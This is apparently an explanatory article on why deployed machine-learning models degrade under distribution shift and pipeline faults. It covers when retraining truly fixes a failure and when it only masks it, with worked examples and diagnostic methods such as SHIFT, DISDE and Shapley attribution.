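# When additional training fixes, and when it masks, the failures of deployed machine-learning models

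## How deployed models fail, and what fixing or masking a failure means

A machine-learning model is a computer program that makes predictions using numerical settings, called parameters, that an algorithm has adjusted to fit past examples. Such models include those hospitals use to estimate patients' risks, those banks use to judge loan applications, and large language models, which generate text. Developers test a model before they deploy it (put it into use), but many models that score well in testing do worse afterwards. Developers usually respond by training the model further. This sometimes removes the cause of the errors, but it can also lower only the measured error while the cause keeps producing errors in other cases. Which happens depends largely on why the model was failing and what the new training changed.

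### How testing works and what it leaves open

A hypothetical hospital score uses a patient's age, temperature, heart rate and blood tests on admission to estimate the patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within two days. The developers collect records of past patients, each with inputs X and an outcome Y (sepsis or no sepsis). A training algorithm computes the model's prediction f(X) for each patient, uses a loss function, L, to measure how far the prediction is from Y, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. It repeats these steps many times.

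The average loss on those same patients is a flattering number, because the model has adapted to them. Developers therefore keep some cases back. Validation cases help them choose between versions of the model, and test cases give the final estimate. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the word "test" for data that played no part in development. The average loss on the test cases stands in for a quantity that nobody can compute directly:

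R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], where (X, Y) comes from the deployment distribution.

A model's training distribution is the population from which its developers drew their data, and its deployment distribution is the population of cases it is used on. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Held-out cases normally come from the same records as the training cases, so a good score on them is evidence that the model performs well on the training distribution, but it is evidence about deployment only as far as the two distributions match.

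The mismatch can go unnoticed when it comes from how the developers split the data. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people. If recordings from one person fall on both sides of the split, the test measures how well the model does on people whose recordings were also in the training data. For a claim about new people, the data amount to 30 cases, not 600. Repeating the split many times gives a steadier result, but it still doesn't measure how well the model does on new people.

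A better way of splitting the data doesn't remove the basic difficulty. In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture for a course on machine learning in healthcare, Kellis calls the task of doing well on an unknown target population "not well-posed" without further assumptions. In the worst case every label flips, and the better a model fits the old population, the worse it does on the new one. Real differences between populations are milder but still large enough to matter. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated a commercial sepsis score on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The score's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

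### Three kinds of shift

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of an outcome given the input. Since P(X, Y) = P(X)P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y), researchers can sort shifts by which term changes.

In an input shift (also called covariate shift), P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a retirement village opens near the hospital and the share of patients over 80 rises from 5% to 20%, but an 82-year-old with given readings is as likely to develop sepsis as before. Kellis presents a theorem that a flexible enough model with unlimited data reaches the lowest possible error on the new population too, provided that every kind of input met in deployment also occurs in training. Problems come from limited data and simple models. A score trained on few older patients will have been fitted mainly to the others, which makes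 it less accurate for the older ones. Average error can also rise because the added patients are harder to predict, and further training on the same inputs will not remove that part of the error.

In a label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose that during an outbreak the share of patients who develop sepsis doubles from 5% to 10%, but patients who will develop it look the same on admission as such patients did before. Suppose also that a set of readings is four times as common among them as among other patients. Before the outbreak, the odds of sepsis given those readings were 1/19 × 4, a probability of about 17%. Now they are 1/9 × 4, or about 31%, but the score still gives 17%. P(Y|X) has therefore changed too, but every patient's odds have grown by the same factor, 19/9, so the ranking of patients stays the same.

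A concept shift (or concept drift) is a change in the relation P(Y|X) beyond what a change in how often the outcome occurs would explain. For example, the hospital might adopt a new definition of sepsis based on organ failure instead of signs of inflammation. The same patients arrive with the same readings, but a feverish patient with sound organs no longer counts as a case. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) notes that medicine went through such a change when it moved from the Sepsis-2 criteria to Sepsis-3.

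The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same three categories to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The categories are idealisations, however. Butler and colleagues hold that in healthcare several terms usually change at once, so a remedy for one pure kind of shift may do little. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) points out that only some shifts make a model worse, so detecting a shift does not mean the model has failed.

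### Causes the three kinds do not capture

The three definitions describe changes in the data, but not what caused them or what the model had learned to rely on. In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), practitioners attributed poor performance in production to data drift, concept drift, data-quality faults such as wrong formats, and edge cases the model had never encountered.

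A pipeline fault is an error in how data are collected or computed, so that the recorded inputs no longer match reality. Suppose a software update on some of the hospital's blood analysers halves the recorded value of lactate, a substance that rises in sepsis. The patients' risk is unchanged, but the score falls. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses X for the true features and X\* for the recorded ones. A fault changes P(X\*|X), and P(Y|X\*) changes as a result. On a dashboard this looks exactly like concept shift, although P(Y|X) has not changed.

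The right fix depends on whether a change in the inputs is real or comes from how the data were measured or processed. Leest and colleagues used reweighting, a correction that assumes an input shift, to estimate how well a model was predicting which customers would leave a music service. When customers' behaviour really had changed, the estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was off by 0.01 on average. When a failed lookup had set the activity of half the customers to zero, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error of assuming that nothing had changed. Butler and colleagues give an invented example in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital and reweighting barely helps. Investigators discover that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements. Recent retraining does not prevent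 such problems either. In a worked example in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a model goes wrong four days after a successful retrain because a software rollout has corrupted its inputs.

Real cases can be smaller and more mixed than these. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts a hospital-acquired gut infection. On live data from 26,864 stays at the University of Michigan, its AUROC was 0.767, against 0.778 in a test on the previous year's research records. When the researchers extracted the live year's data again through the slower research pipeline, the AUROC was 0.783. By these figures, the live data feed accounted for the whole loss and the change of year for none of it, though the differences were not statistically significant. The predicted probabilities also became less accurate, but mostly with the change of year. The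 Brier score, on which lower is better, rose from 0.163 to 0.186 with the change of year and then only to 0.189 with the live feed. The model thus had two weaknesses with different sources, and retraining on the research records would not have fixed the one caused by the feed.

Some failures originate in training. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in deployment. If nurses order a lactate test mainly when they already suspect sepsis, a model that scores sepsis risk can learn to treat the order itself as a sign of high risk, and it will make errors in a hospital that tests everyone. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) describes a hypothetical classifier of pet photographs, trained on data in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. It fails when those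 proportions reverse, even though the training data included some outdoor cats. The paper distinguishes this from failures under conditions absent from the training data, such as when a model trained only on daytime photographs is given ones taken at night. In that case, the training examples don't determine what the correct behaviour is.

A deployed model can also change the data used to evaluate and retrain it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe an alarm that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. When it sounds, staff give fluids and prevent the episode, so the record shows a false alarm. The more useful the alarm is, the faster its accuracy appears to decay. A model retrained on those records would learn to treat the warning signs as harmless.

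### What "additional training" covers

People use the phrase for several operations that differ a good deal in what they alter.

Recalibration is the lightest. It leaves the model as it is and maps its output to a new value, commonly by

log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(old).

Changing the intercept a raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, and changing the slope b spreads the predictions out or draws them closer together. In the outbreak above, setting a = ln(19/9) ≈ 0.75 and b = 1 repairs the score completely. Recalibration with a positive b keeps the patients in the same order, so it cannot restore a model's lost ability to tell sick patients from well ones. *Learning from drops*, a review of AI in blood tests for cancer, recommends recalibration when a model still discriminates but its probabilities are off, and re-estimating the effects of individual inputs when their relation to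 the outcome has changed. Updates that estimate more parameters need more data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy performed better than no updating, and that full refitting never performed better than recalibration.

Scheduled retraining refits the model at fixed intervals, either from scratch or from its current weights, and may change every parameter. Training only on recent cases can overwrite what the model learned from older ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, while training on all the data ever collected can make it slow to adapt to a real change, as Feng and colleagues warn.

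Reweighting keeps the old cases but changes how much each one counts. For an input shift, the weight of a case x is q(x)/p(x), its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training. In the retirement village example, each patient over 80 counts 20/5 = 4 times and each younger patient counts 80/95 ≈ 0.84 times. The method needs inputs from the new population but no outcomes, so it is useful when outcomes arrive late. It cannot help with kinds of patients missing from the training data, and a few very large weights make the result erratic.

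Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, targeted dataset, often the cases it got wrong. Engineers may update every layer of a neural network or only the last one. If they update only the last layer, the network extracts the same features from its input as before but combines them differently.

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people or an automatic grader score them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. This changes what the model tends to do in the situations that came up in training. The method doesn't require recorded correct answers, but an error that the graders overlook earns the same reward as a good answer.

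All five act on the model or its output. None repairs a blood analyser or changes how staff respond to an alarm.

### Fix, mask and two outcomes in between

A fix stops the cause of a failure from producing errors, even in cases that weren't used to train the model or choose between versions. A mask lowers measured error, but the cause still produces errors in cases outside the measurement. Two partial results fall between these. A patch corrects the known failing cases, but the model still gets new cases of the same kind wrong. A repair that breaks other cases stops the original errors but adds errors in cases the model previously got right.

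These distinctions follow a standard that model-repair researchers already use. In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) say that repair, like medical treatment, should correct the observed failures and similar future ones while leaving the healthy part alone. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) measures each requirement. Efficacy is the repaired network's accuracy on the cases targeted for repair, generalisation is the gain in accuracy on similar cases outside that set, and drawdown is the accuracy lost on dissimilar ones. Its method guarantees 100% efficacy, but engineers still have to measure generalisation and drawdown.

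In this extension of the earlier example, the fault that halves lactate values affects three wards. The hospital's test set holds 1,000 patients from ward A, 200 of them with faulty values. The score is wrong for 40% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800, which makes 80 + 40 = 120 errors, or 12%. After a change to the system, the error rate on the test set is 5%. The invented figures below show four situations that would each produce this result.

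| | Test set (known patients, ward A) | New patients with faulty values, ward A | New patients with faulty values, other wards | Surgical patients, no fault, absent from the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 12% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Fix | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Patch | 5% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Repair that breaks other cases | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Mask | 5% | 5% | 40% | 5% |

The fix might be to correct the conversion in the analyser software, which requires no training. The patch could come from fine-tuning the model on the 200 known patients until it memorises them. The third row could result from retraining that taught the model to ignore lactate. The fault would then no longer affect predictions, but predictions would get worse for surgical patients, for whom lactate was the best clue. In the last row, the model has learned to add some risk to its predictions for anyone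 on ward A.

A fresh sample of patients from ward A would expose the patch but not the mask, which works for everyone on that ward. It would also miss the harm to surgical patients. A patch is the more respectable of the two incomplete remedies as long as people describe it as a patch, but it becomes a mask if the hospital reports it as a cure based on the known cases.

Updates that raise a model's average accuracy but introduce new errors are easy to find. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counted negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong, in small open language models. Between two versions of the Qwen model, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions rose by 2.1 points. Yet the newer version got 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that the older one had answered correctly wrong,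 and roughly 430 gains on other questions offset these losses. On school mathematics problems, the same update raised accuracy by 3.1 points, and only 2.6% of the correct answers flipped. Many of the lost exam answers were probably shaky to begin with, since flips clustered where the older version had been least confident. These updates were general upgrades, not attempts at repair, but retraining a model to repair it has similar effects. *NeuRecover* (2022) reports a "shuffling effect" in image classifiers, with many improvements and many regressions at once, even within a single class.

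### The order of work

The definitions imply measuring the failure first, then finding its cause, choosing a remedy and testing the result. Feng and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals respond to an alarm by investigating the root cause before deciding on a correction. Tanno and colleagues' repair method also identifies the cause before treating it.

Before a team can fix a deployed model's failures, it has to choose how to measure them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a deployed sepsis score had an area under the curve of 0.86 when each hospital stay was counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction was counted separately. When predictions were counted separately, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A team that tracked only the per-stay figure might see nothing to fix.

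The cause then narrows the choice of remedy. If risk has risen uniformly, the model needs recalibration. If the definition of the outcome has changed, it needs retraining on newly labelled cases. If an analyser is broken, a technician needs to fix it. The final test has to include cases where the model would still fail if the cause were present, and cases where the remedy could have made its predictions worse. For the sepsis score, the first group is new patients on all three affected wards, and the second is the surgical patients.

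## Measuring the drop and finding its cause

To show that a deployed model has got worse, a team has to compare its current performance with its performance before deployment, but the outcomes needed to measure current performance often take weeks to arrive. At the music service that Leest and colleagues studied, the model predicts seven days before a subscription expires whether the customer will fail to renew within 30 days after expiry, so the outcome is known 37 days after the prediction. A bank may wait months to find out whether a borrower defaults. The first outcomes to arrive can also be unrepresentative. Among recently issued loans, for example, only those that ended early have a known outcome.

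### Noise and hidden subgroups

Once the labels are in, a small drop may still be noise. The standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* cases is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). Suppose a model got 85% of 1,000 old cases right and 83% of 1,000 new ones. The estimated drop is 2 points, but the 95% margin of error is about 3.2 points either way, so the model may not have got worse. With 5,000 cases from each period, the margin falls to 1.4 points and the drop looks real. But a subgroup that makes up 5% of those cases has only 250 in each period, so its margin is 6.4 points.

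*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. If the whole loss fell on a tenth of the patients, the model's accuracy for them would have dropped by 20 points, yet few people would act on an overall difference of 2 points. Searching for such a group can also mislead, because a team that tests 40 subgroups at the 5% level will find about two "significant" drops even if nothing has changed.

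Singh and colleagues' tests, called SHIFT, avoid this by splitting the data. The team first sets a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance for the drop in performance. SHIFT uses one part of the data to train models that pick out the cases with the largest apparent drop, then uses the rest to test whether that subgroup's drop exceeds the tolerance. It does this once for drops due to a different mix of inputs and once for drops due to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. If either test finds a problem, a second stage checks whether a change in a few variables could explain it. SHIFT flags every set of variables it cannot rule out as an explanation, so it tends to flag more sets when the dataset is small, and a person still has to investigate them.

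In one case study, a neural network trained on census data from Nebraska predicted which people in Louisiana had public health insurance. Its accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana on average, and 19.4 points lower in a subgroup that made up half the population. SHIFT's second stage pointed to demographic variables. Singh and colleagues then compared two remedies. Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUROC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic variables, raised the AUROC to 0.748. The confidence intervals overlap, so the targeted update may not be better overall. But full retraining made the model much worse for some people. In the subgroup it harmed most, the AUROC was 0.418 after full retraining and 0.664 after the targeted update, although these intervals are wide and also overlap.

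The other case study ended without any training. A readmission model lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves patients with little or no insurance. It lost 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged changes in both the distribution of one input, the number of emergency department visits, and that input's relation to the outcome. The researchers took this as a hint that the two hospitals defined the variable differently, and they found that the hospitals did extract it differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test no longer detected a subgroup harmed by the changed mix of inputs.

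SHIFT provides weaker evidence when it finds no change than when it finds one. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each of two populations, it detected a planted change in the relation between inputs and outcome in only 56% of runs, though two general-purpose tests detected it in just 26% and 6%.

### Why drift alarms are poor guides to error

A drift detector measures how much a model's inputs have changed, not how many more errors the model makes. Engineers commonly rely on one while labels are missing and treat its alarm as a sign that performance is falling.

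*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined how closely the two go together during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study covered eight tasks on supply-chain records, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping conditions. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July, and tested them on later ones. The models used conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Calibration adjusts the size of these sets so that a chosen share of them, here 90%, contain the right answer. That share is called the coverage, and it is guaranteed only if new cases resemble the calibration cases.

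All eight tasks went through the same disruption, but they lost very different amounts of coverage. Coverage for payment terms fell by 77.1 points, from 90.8% to 13.7%, and quarterly retraining later recovered only part of the loss. Coverage for the sales office fell by 0.1 points. Three standard drift detectors found a shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the coverage lost.

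The correlation of 0.19 is weak evidence, since with eight tasks its approximate 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Lee also counted one of the detectors, the population stability index, as having found a shift at any value above 0.002, whereas the conventional alarm level is 0.1. An alarm set at that level might have been more selective. Still, another detector, a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones, was right more than 99.9% of the time on every task, including the one where performance barely dropped. Its accuracy was so close to the maximum even for a harmless shift that it could not have risen noticeably for a harmful one.

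The way each model used its inputs distinguished the tasks better. Lee measured the share of each model's feature importance that came from its top feature, and this share correlated 0.83 with the coverage lost. The model for shipping conditions, which lost 71.6 points, relied mainly on the sales document number. Only about 2% of all the document numbers in the training and test records appeared in both. The sales-office model also used the sales organisation, a field whose values were much more stable. Lee calculated this share before looking at the test period, so a team could use it as an early warning, but mainly for gradient-boosted trees (models built from many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it). The correlation was 0.43 for neural networks.

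Drift in a feature that the model ignores does not lower the model's score, and drift towards easier cases can even raise it. To find out how a shift has affected the model, a team has to compare the model's errors as well as the data from before and after the shift.

### DISDE: splitting the drop into three terms

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses a method called DISDE to find the cause of a drop in performance. Let P be the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. R_P(x) is the model's average loss on cases with input x under P, and R_Q(x) is its average loss on cases with input x under Q. If R_Q(x) is higher than R_P(x), the relation between input and outcome has changed in a way that hurts the model. But the two can be compared only for inputs that occur in both distributions. For example, if the training data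 came from a hospital with no patients over 80, we can't know how well the model would have done on such patients there.

DISDE therefore introduces a third, artificial population S, which contains mainly the inputs that are common in both. Its density is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the old and new populations. The total increase in loss then splits into three terms:

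E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first term is the part of the drop caused by harder but familiar inputs appearing more often. The second is the part caused by a change in P(Y|X), measured on inputs that both populations share. The third is the part caused by inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Suppose a sepsis score moves from one hospital to another and age group is the only input that matters. These figures are invented.

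| Age group | Share at old hospital | Share at new hospital | Share in S | Error rate, old | Error rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 8% |
| 65 to 80 | 25% | 25% | 40% | 12% | 16% |
| Over 80 | 0% | 50% | 0% | none | 24% |

The overall error rate rises from 6% to 18%. Applying the old error rates to the shares in S gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2%, so the first term is 1.2 points. Applying the new error rates to the same shares gives 11.2%, so the second term is 4 points. The third term is the remaining 6.8 points, which come mostly from patients over 80.

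Nobody can draw up such a table for dozens of inputs, so DISDE uses a classifier instead. An analyst pools equal numbers of old and new cases and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The analyst then weights each old case by the estimated probability that it is new, and each new case by the estimated probability that it is old. Cases that are hard to classify therefore count most. In the example, an old patient under 65 gets a weight of 0.25 and one aged 65 to 80 gets 0.5, which turns the old shares of 75% and 25% into 60% and 40%. Other definitions of S are possible, and Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions depended little on the choice. They also warn that the line between the first term and the third is partly arbitrary.

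The remedy depends on which term is large. If the first is large, reweighting the existing training data may be enough. If the second is large, the old labels no longer describe the new population, so the team needs new labels or an input that explains the difference. If the third is large, the team needs labelled examples of the new kinds of case.

Cai and colleagues tried this on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had left education out of its inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of being employed in the two states. DISDE attributed much of the drop to the second term. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from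 Maryland.

In two further cases, the drop came from whom the researchers had sampled. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population, and the loss was mainly in the third term. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data merely overrepresented young people, the first term was larger, and reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. In all three cases, the remedy suggested by DISDE worked. But the researchers had created these shifts and already knew the causes, and they did not compare the matching remedy with the others, which might also have helped.

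The decomposition can also show why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues studied a neural network that classifies land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Domain-adversarial training, a well-known remedy, trains the network to produce similar internal features for old and new images. It did no better on the new images than ordinary training. DISDE showed that it had reduced the loss from shifted features, as its designers intended, but had increased the loss from a changed relation between features and labels. The network had made the features similar partly by changing how they related to land use in the two periods. A team that monitored only the similarity of the features would have judged the remedy a success.

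### Dividing the drop among causal mechanisms

DISDE treats all the inputs as one block. Identifying which input changed is harder, because a change in one can shift others. If the patient population gets older, blood pressure readings shift too, and a simple comparison flags both.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, address this with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. The variables with arrows into X_j are its parents, PA_j. The joint distribution is then a product of one piece per variable:

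P(X_1, …, X_n) = P(X_1|PA_1) × … × P(X_n|PA_n).

Each piece is a causal mechanism, and the idea is that one can change while the others stay the same. If only the age mix has changed, P(age) is different but P(blood pressure|age) is not, so the whole effect comes from the change in P(age).

To find out how much each mechanism matters, an analyst replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and records how the result changes. But the answer depends on the order. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% with nothing changed, 86% with only P(X) changed, 80% with only P(Y|X) changed, and 70% with both changed. Replacing P(X) first lowers accuracy by 4 points, and then replacing P(Y|X) lowers it by another 16. In the opposite order, each replacement lowers it by 10 points.

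Budhathoki and colleagues average each distribution's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a joint payoff among the players in a game. P(X) accounts for (4 + 10)/2 = 7 points and P(Y|X) for (16 + 10)/2 = 13 points, which add up to the full drop of 20.

These shares don't predict how much accuracy each repair would recover, so a team deciding what to repair first should compare the gains from each repair. Undoing the change in P(Y|X) would raise accuracy from 70% to 86%, a gain of 16 points, although its share is 13. Undoing only the change in P(X) would raise accuracy to 80%, a gain of 10 points, although its share is 7. The gains are larger than the shares because the two changes together reduce accuracy by 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value assigns 3 of those points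 to each change, but undoing either change recovers all 6.

Budhathoki and colleagues designed their method to explain changes in data, such as a retailer's average stock level. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, applied the same idea to a model's loss. Their paper includes a small example in which Y = θX + noise and the model predicts φX. The average squared error is then the noise variance plus (θ − φ)² × E[X²]. If φ = θ, the second term is zero, so a shift in the inputs doesn't change the error. Suppose that φ = 1, that X has variance 1, that its mean moves from 0 to 2, and that θ moves from 1 to 1.5. The input shift alone adds nothing to the error and the changed relation alone adds 0.25, but both together add 1.25. The Shapley shares are 0.5 for the inputs and 0.75 for the relation. The inputs receive a share because their shift increases the error once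 θ no longer equals φ.

The mixed situations, with one mechanism old and another new, never occur, so an analyst must estimate them by reweighting old cases. Weighting by q(x)/p(x) simulates a population in which only P(X) has changed, and weighting by q(y|x)/p(y|x) simulates one in which only P(Y|X) has. The number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes replacing the mechanisms one at a time, in a single causal order. Ten mechanisms then require 9 estimates instead of 1,024, but the result depends on that order. In the example above, this method would assign 4 points to P(X) and 16 to P(Y|X).

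Zhang and colleagues tested their version on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing many of the older patients, and applied it to 250 patients from the South. The Brier score worsened by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the age mix. They then added older patients from the Midwest to the training data, which reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the two datasets combined or on the 250 southern patients alone. The diagnosis was useful because data from the South were scarce but older patients from the Midwest were available. With many thousands of southern records, plain retraining might have done as well.

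*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) examines models that outline brain lesions in scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The data came from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. Such a model may do badly elsewhere because the scanners produce different images or because the experts draw lesions differently. The researchers measured performance with the Dice score, the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's.

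| Experiment | Contribution of annotation | Contribution of image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one annotator, test on the others | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Train on three centres, test on the fourth | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In both experiments, the right mechanism has the larger average. But every spread is bigger than its average, so the attribution for any single pair of annotators or hospitals could easily be wrong. Gordaliza and colleagues also say they still need to validate the method on synthetic data, where the true contributions are known. If the averages hold up, they matter for retraining. A model retrained on a new hospital's outlines will agree better with that hospital's annotators, but if only the annotation differed, it will not necessarily be any better at finding lesions. In that case, Gordaliza and colleagues recommend standardising the annotation.

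### When the recorded data are wrong

The methods described so far assume that the inputs were recorded correctly. The churn experiment by Leest and colleagues, partly described earlier, shows what happens when the records are wrong.

The music service counts how much each customer listens, and low activity is a sign that a customer may leave. One week the recorded activity falls. Customers may be listening less, or a table join, the database operation that matches customers to their listening records, may have failed and the pipeline filled in zeros. The data look similar in both cases, but more customers are about to leave only in the first.

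Using real customer data, the researchers simulated the behaviour change by sampling more low-activity customers, and the failed join by setting activity to zero for a random half of the customers. They also combined the two. They then tried to estimate the model's current F1 score without current labels, using two methods that make opposite assumptions.

If many customers now show zero activity, importance weighting, the reweighting described earlier, gives more weight to customers in the old data with zero activity, who were likely to leave. This is correct if the inactivity is real. After a failed join, however, many of the zeros belong to active customers who will stay.

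Optimal transport matches current records with old ones so that the total distance between matched records is as small as possible. Each current record is then given the label of its match. This assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not. The assumption suits a failed join, but when customers have actually lost interest, the method gives them the labels of customers who had not.

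These are the average errors in the estimated F1 score over 30 draws of the data.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The table join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds. When the assumption fails, the method does worse than assuming that nothing has changed. When both changes occur together, neither method is useful. More data of the same kind would not help, because the team cannot tell from the recorded inputs which situation it is in.

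Suppose that 20% of customers are truly inactive and half of them will leave, while only 5% of the other customers will. A failed join then sets the activity of a random half of all customers to zero. Now 60% of customers show zero activity, made up of the 20% who really are inactive and another 40% who are not. The share of this group that will leave is (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.05)/0.60 = 20%. The old model gives all of them a 50% risk, which is far too high on average. A model retrained on these records would learn 20%, and its measured error would fall even though the join was still broken.

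But the retrained model would give truly inactive customers a risk of 20% when half of them are about to leave, and it would keep doing so after an engineer repaired the join. Retraining has therefore masked the fault. If activity is the model's only clue, no amount of training on these records can separate the two groups, because the failed join has erased the difference between them.

Information about the pipeline helps. Many data systems can record whether a join succeeded for each customer, how old a stored value is, and which version of the software calculated it. Leest and colleagues use such records to reproduce a known fault on old, labelled data. If the join now fails for 30% of customers, they make it fail for 30% of the old ones. They then reweight the old customers to match the current mix, using only data the fault has not affected, and run the model on the result. They run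 it again without the fault to estimate how much a repair would help.

On the churn data, with faults that cause missing values, the combined method's F1 estimates were off by 0.068 on average, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting, 0.112 for assuming no change, and 0.157 for optimal transport. An error of 0.068 is still large, and the researchers had specified which faults were present, although identifying them is much of the work in practice.

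In a simulated twelve-week run with five faults, the size of a fault did not reliably indicate how much it hurt performance. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little, while a wrong mapping of payment methods did the most damage. By week 12, the activity data was badly out of date, but refreshing it would have slightly lowered the F1 score because the model would have caught fewer of the customers who left. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish.

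In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed organising the search for a cause around a system map, a set of causal graphs at different levels of detail. The top graph shows how data pass from the pipeline to the model and on to the decisions that staff make with its predictions. When something shifts, engineers first use an attribution method, such as Shapley values, to find the responsible subsystem and so the right team to call. They then open a more detailed graph of that subsystem, which includes conditions such as parsing errors and out-of-date tables. If nothing inside the system explains the shift, they use a graph of the outside world to check for possible causes such as a service outage or a younger customer base.

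When recorded activity has fallen and no known fault or outside event explains it, the proposal puts the case in a category called "cannot determine". This stops a team from concluding that customers must have changed merely because it has found no bug. The paper illustrates the proposed maps with an invented promotion system and sets out a research agenda, but it doesn't test whether the maps lead engineers to the right cause or how much work it takes to keep them up to date.

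### What the methods assume

The methods differ in what they need from the user.

| Method | Labelled cases | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Old and new | A minimum subgroup size and drop, chosen in advance | Whether any subgroup has a large drop, and which variables might explain it |
| DISDE | Old and new | Some inputs common to both populations | Three terms that add up to the drop |
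| Shapley attribution | Old and new | A correct causal graph, all relevant variables recorded, overlap | A share of the drop for each mechanism |
| Reproducing pipeline faults | Old only | Records of how each value was produced | Current performance and the gain from each repair |
| SGShift | New, plus the old model | A change that involves few features | The features whose relation to the outcome changed |

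The causal graph is the most demanding requirement. Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to show why their method needs it. Suppose either that X causes Y and the average of X rises, or that Y causes X and the average of Y rises. A given linear model can lose exactly the same amount of accuracy in both cases, but the cause is a change in P(X) in the first and in P(Y) in the second. Observational data alone generally cannot determine the direction of causation. When the researchers gave their method a graph with the arrow reversed, it attributed part of the drop to each mechanism. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes Budhathoki and colleagues' method as starting from a "correctly assumed causal graph", so the user still has to supply one.

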